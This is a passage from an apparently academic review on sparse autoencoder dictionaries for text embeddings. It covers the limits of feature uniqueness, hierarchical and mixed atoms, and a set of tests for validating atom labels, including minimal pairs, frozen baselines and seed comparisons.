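where pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the feature and C is an unknown constant. This fits the results on artificial data, where dictionaries recovered the common features and missed the rare ones. But the guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with √m, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, times another unknown constant. The theory is therefore compatible with the 70% of atoms that persisted in every larger dictionary, but doesn't predict that figure.

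Uniqueness also breaks down for features in a hierarchy. Suppose the jazz feature is active only when the music feature is. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_music a_music + z_jazz a_jazz = (z_music + λz_jazz) a_music + z_jazz (a_jazz − λa_music)

Both sides give the same vector with the same number of active atoms, and both versions of the jazz atom fire on the same texts, so the label "jazz" suits either. But their directions differ, so removing the jazz atom from a query could remove more or less of the query's connection to music, depending on which version training found. A correct label therefore doesn't fully determine what an edit will do.

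Some atoms with several meanings may also be mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate. In a Gemini dictionary of about 4,000 atoms, one atom fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. The dictionary of 131,000 atoms has separate atoms for these. If "Ajax" is such a mixture, a larger dictionary should split it into separate atoms for the club, the ship and the hero.

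### Use without true features

Some uses of a dictionary do not require true features. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery because researchers can check the result without the atom. Suppose an atom leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest get more clicks. A person or a language model can mark which headlines mention protest, and the researcher can then compare the clicks. This check works even if the atom misses half of these headlines or would change with another seed. The same faults would make the atom unreliable for detecting protest headlines or editing a search.

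This argument is convincing, and the successful hypotheses from headlines, reviews and speeches support it. Some other uses also have a direct measure of success. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a method that removes atoms associated with particular languages from pooled multilingual embeddings to improve search across languages. Search quality shows whether this works, even if the atoms' labels are imprecise.

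The defence does not cover explanations of an embedding. If an atom labelled "Industrial Safety" supposedly explains why a document matched a query, reading the document can confirm that it is about safety, but not that the vector represents safety along the atom's direction or that this raised the score. The explanation is only correct if the label is true of the atom itself.

### Tests an atom should pass

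Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label. It is weak if the label rests only on selected texts that activate the atom, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen texts. Strong evidence also includes hard negatives, which are texts that nearly fit the label, and shows that the label separates the atom from similar ones. By this standard, Shin and Kim's labels have weak support and O'Neill and colleagues' have moderate support. Five tests together would go further, each aimed at a different error:

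| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| New sentences written to fit the label | The atom follows a word or phrase, or fires on only part of what the label describes |
| Minimal pairs | The atom responds to something that usually accompanies the labelled property |
| Frozen baseline | The score requires no learned atoms |
| Several seeds | The atom is an accident of one training run |
| Outside vocabulary | The label fits only because someone wrote it to match the atom |

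The writer of the new sentences should see the atom's label but not its top texts, or the sentences will copy the wording of those texts. "Workers must switch off the saw before they clean it" fits the label "Industrial Safety" without using the word "safety". If the atom fires only when that word appears, it represents the word rather than the topic. In the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, the language model imitated the atom's own examples and never saw a label.

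A minimal pair changes only the property in question, as in "The factory changed its rules to protect the workers" and "The factory changed its rules to please the workers". If the label is right, the atom's score should be higher for the first sentence. Researchers should compare the scores before the Top-k step, because that step can drop an atom from the code just because other atoms' scores rise. An atom whose score was equally likely to be higher for either sentence would get ten pairs right once in 1,024 tries, so in a dictionary of 12,288 such atoms, about 12 would pass by luck. With 20 pairs, it is unlikely that any would.

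Frozen dictionaries should go through the same labelling and sentence tests as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the gap separately for each measure. A dictionary trained on a randomised embedding model would add another baseline, for atoms that come from the text alone.

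A researcher can test the label as well as the direction across seeds by labeling an atom from one run and using that label to predict when the matching atom in another run fires. A label that depends on quirks of the first run's top sentences should give less accurate predictions.

The last test needs categories that people drew up without looking at the model. A thesaurus is one source, since its editors group words under headings such as safety or music. Researchers could write plain sentences with the words under one heading, choose the atom that best separates these sentences from others, and measure its precision and coverage on words they had held back. Grammatical tags also work if training did not use them.

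Peng and colleagues used an outside vocabulary of this kind, drawn from hierarchies of places and species. For each category, they chose the best atom and threshold on one set of texts and computed F1 on another. Their largest dictionaries may do better partly because they have more atoms to choose from, since a larger set of random directions also contains better matches. Repeating the search in frozen dictionaries of each size would show how much of the advantage comes from size alone.
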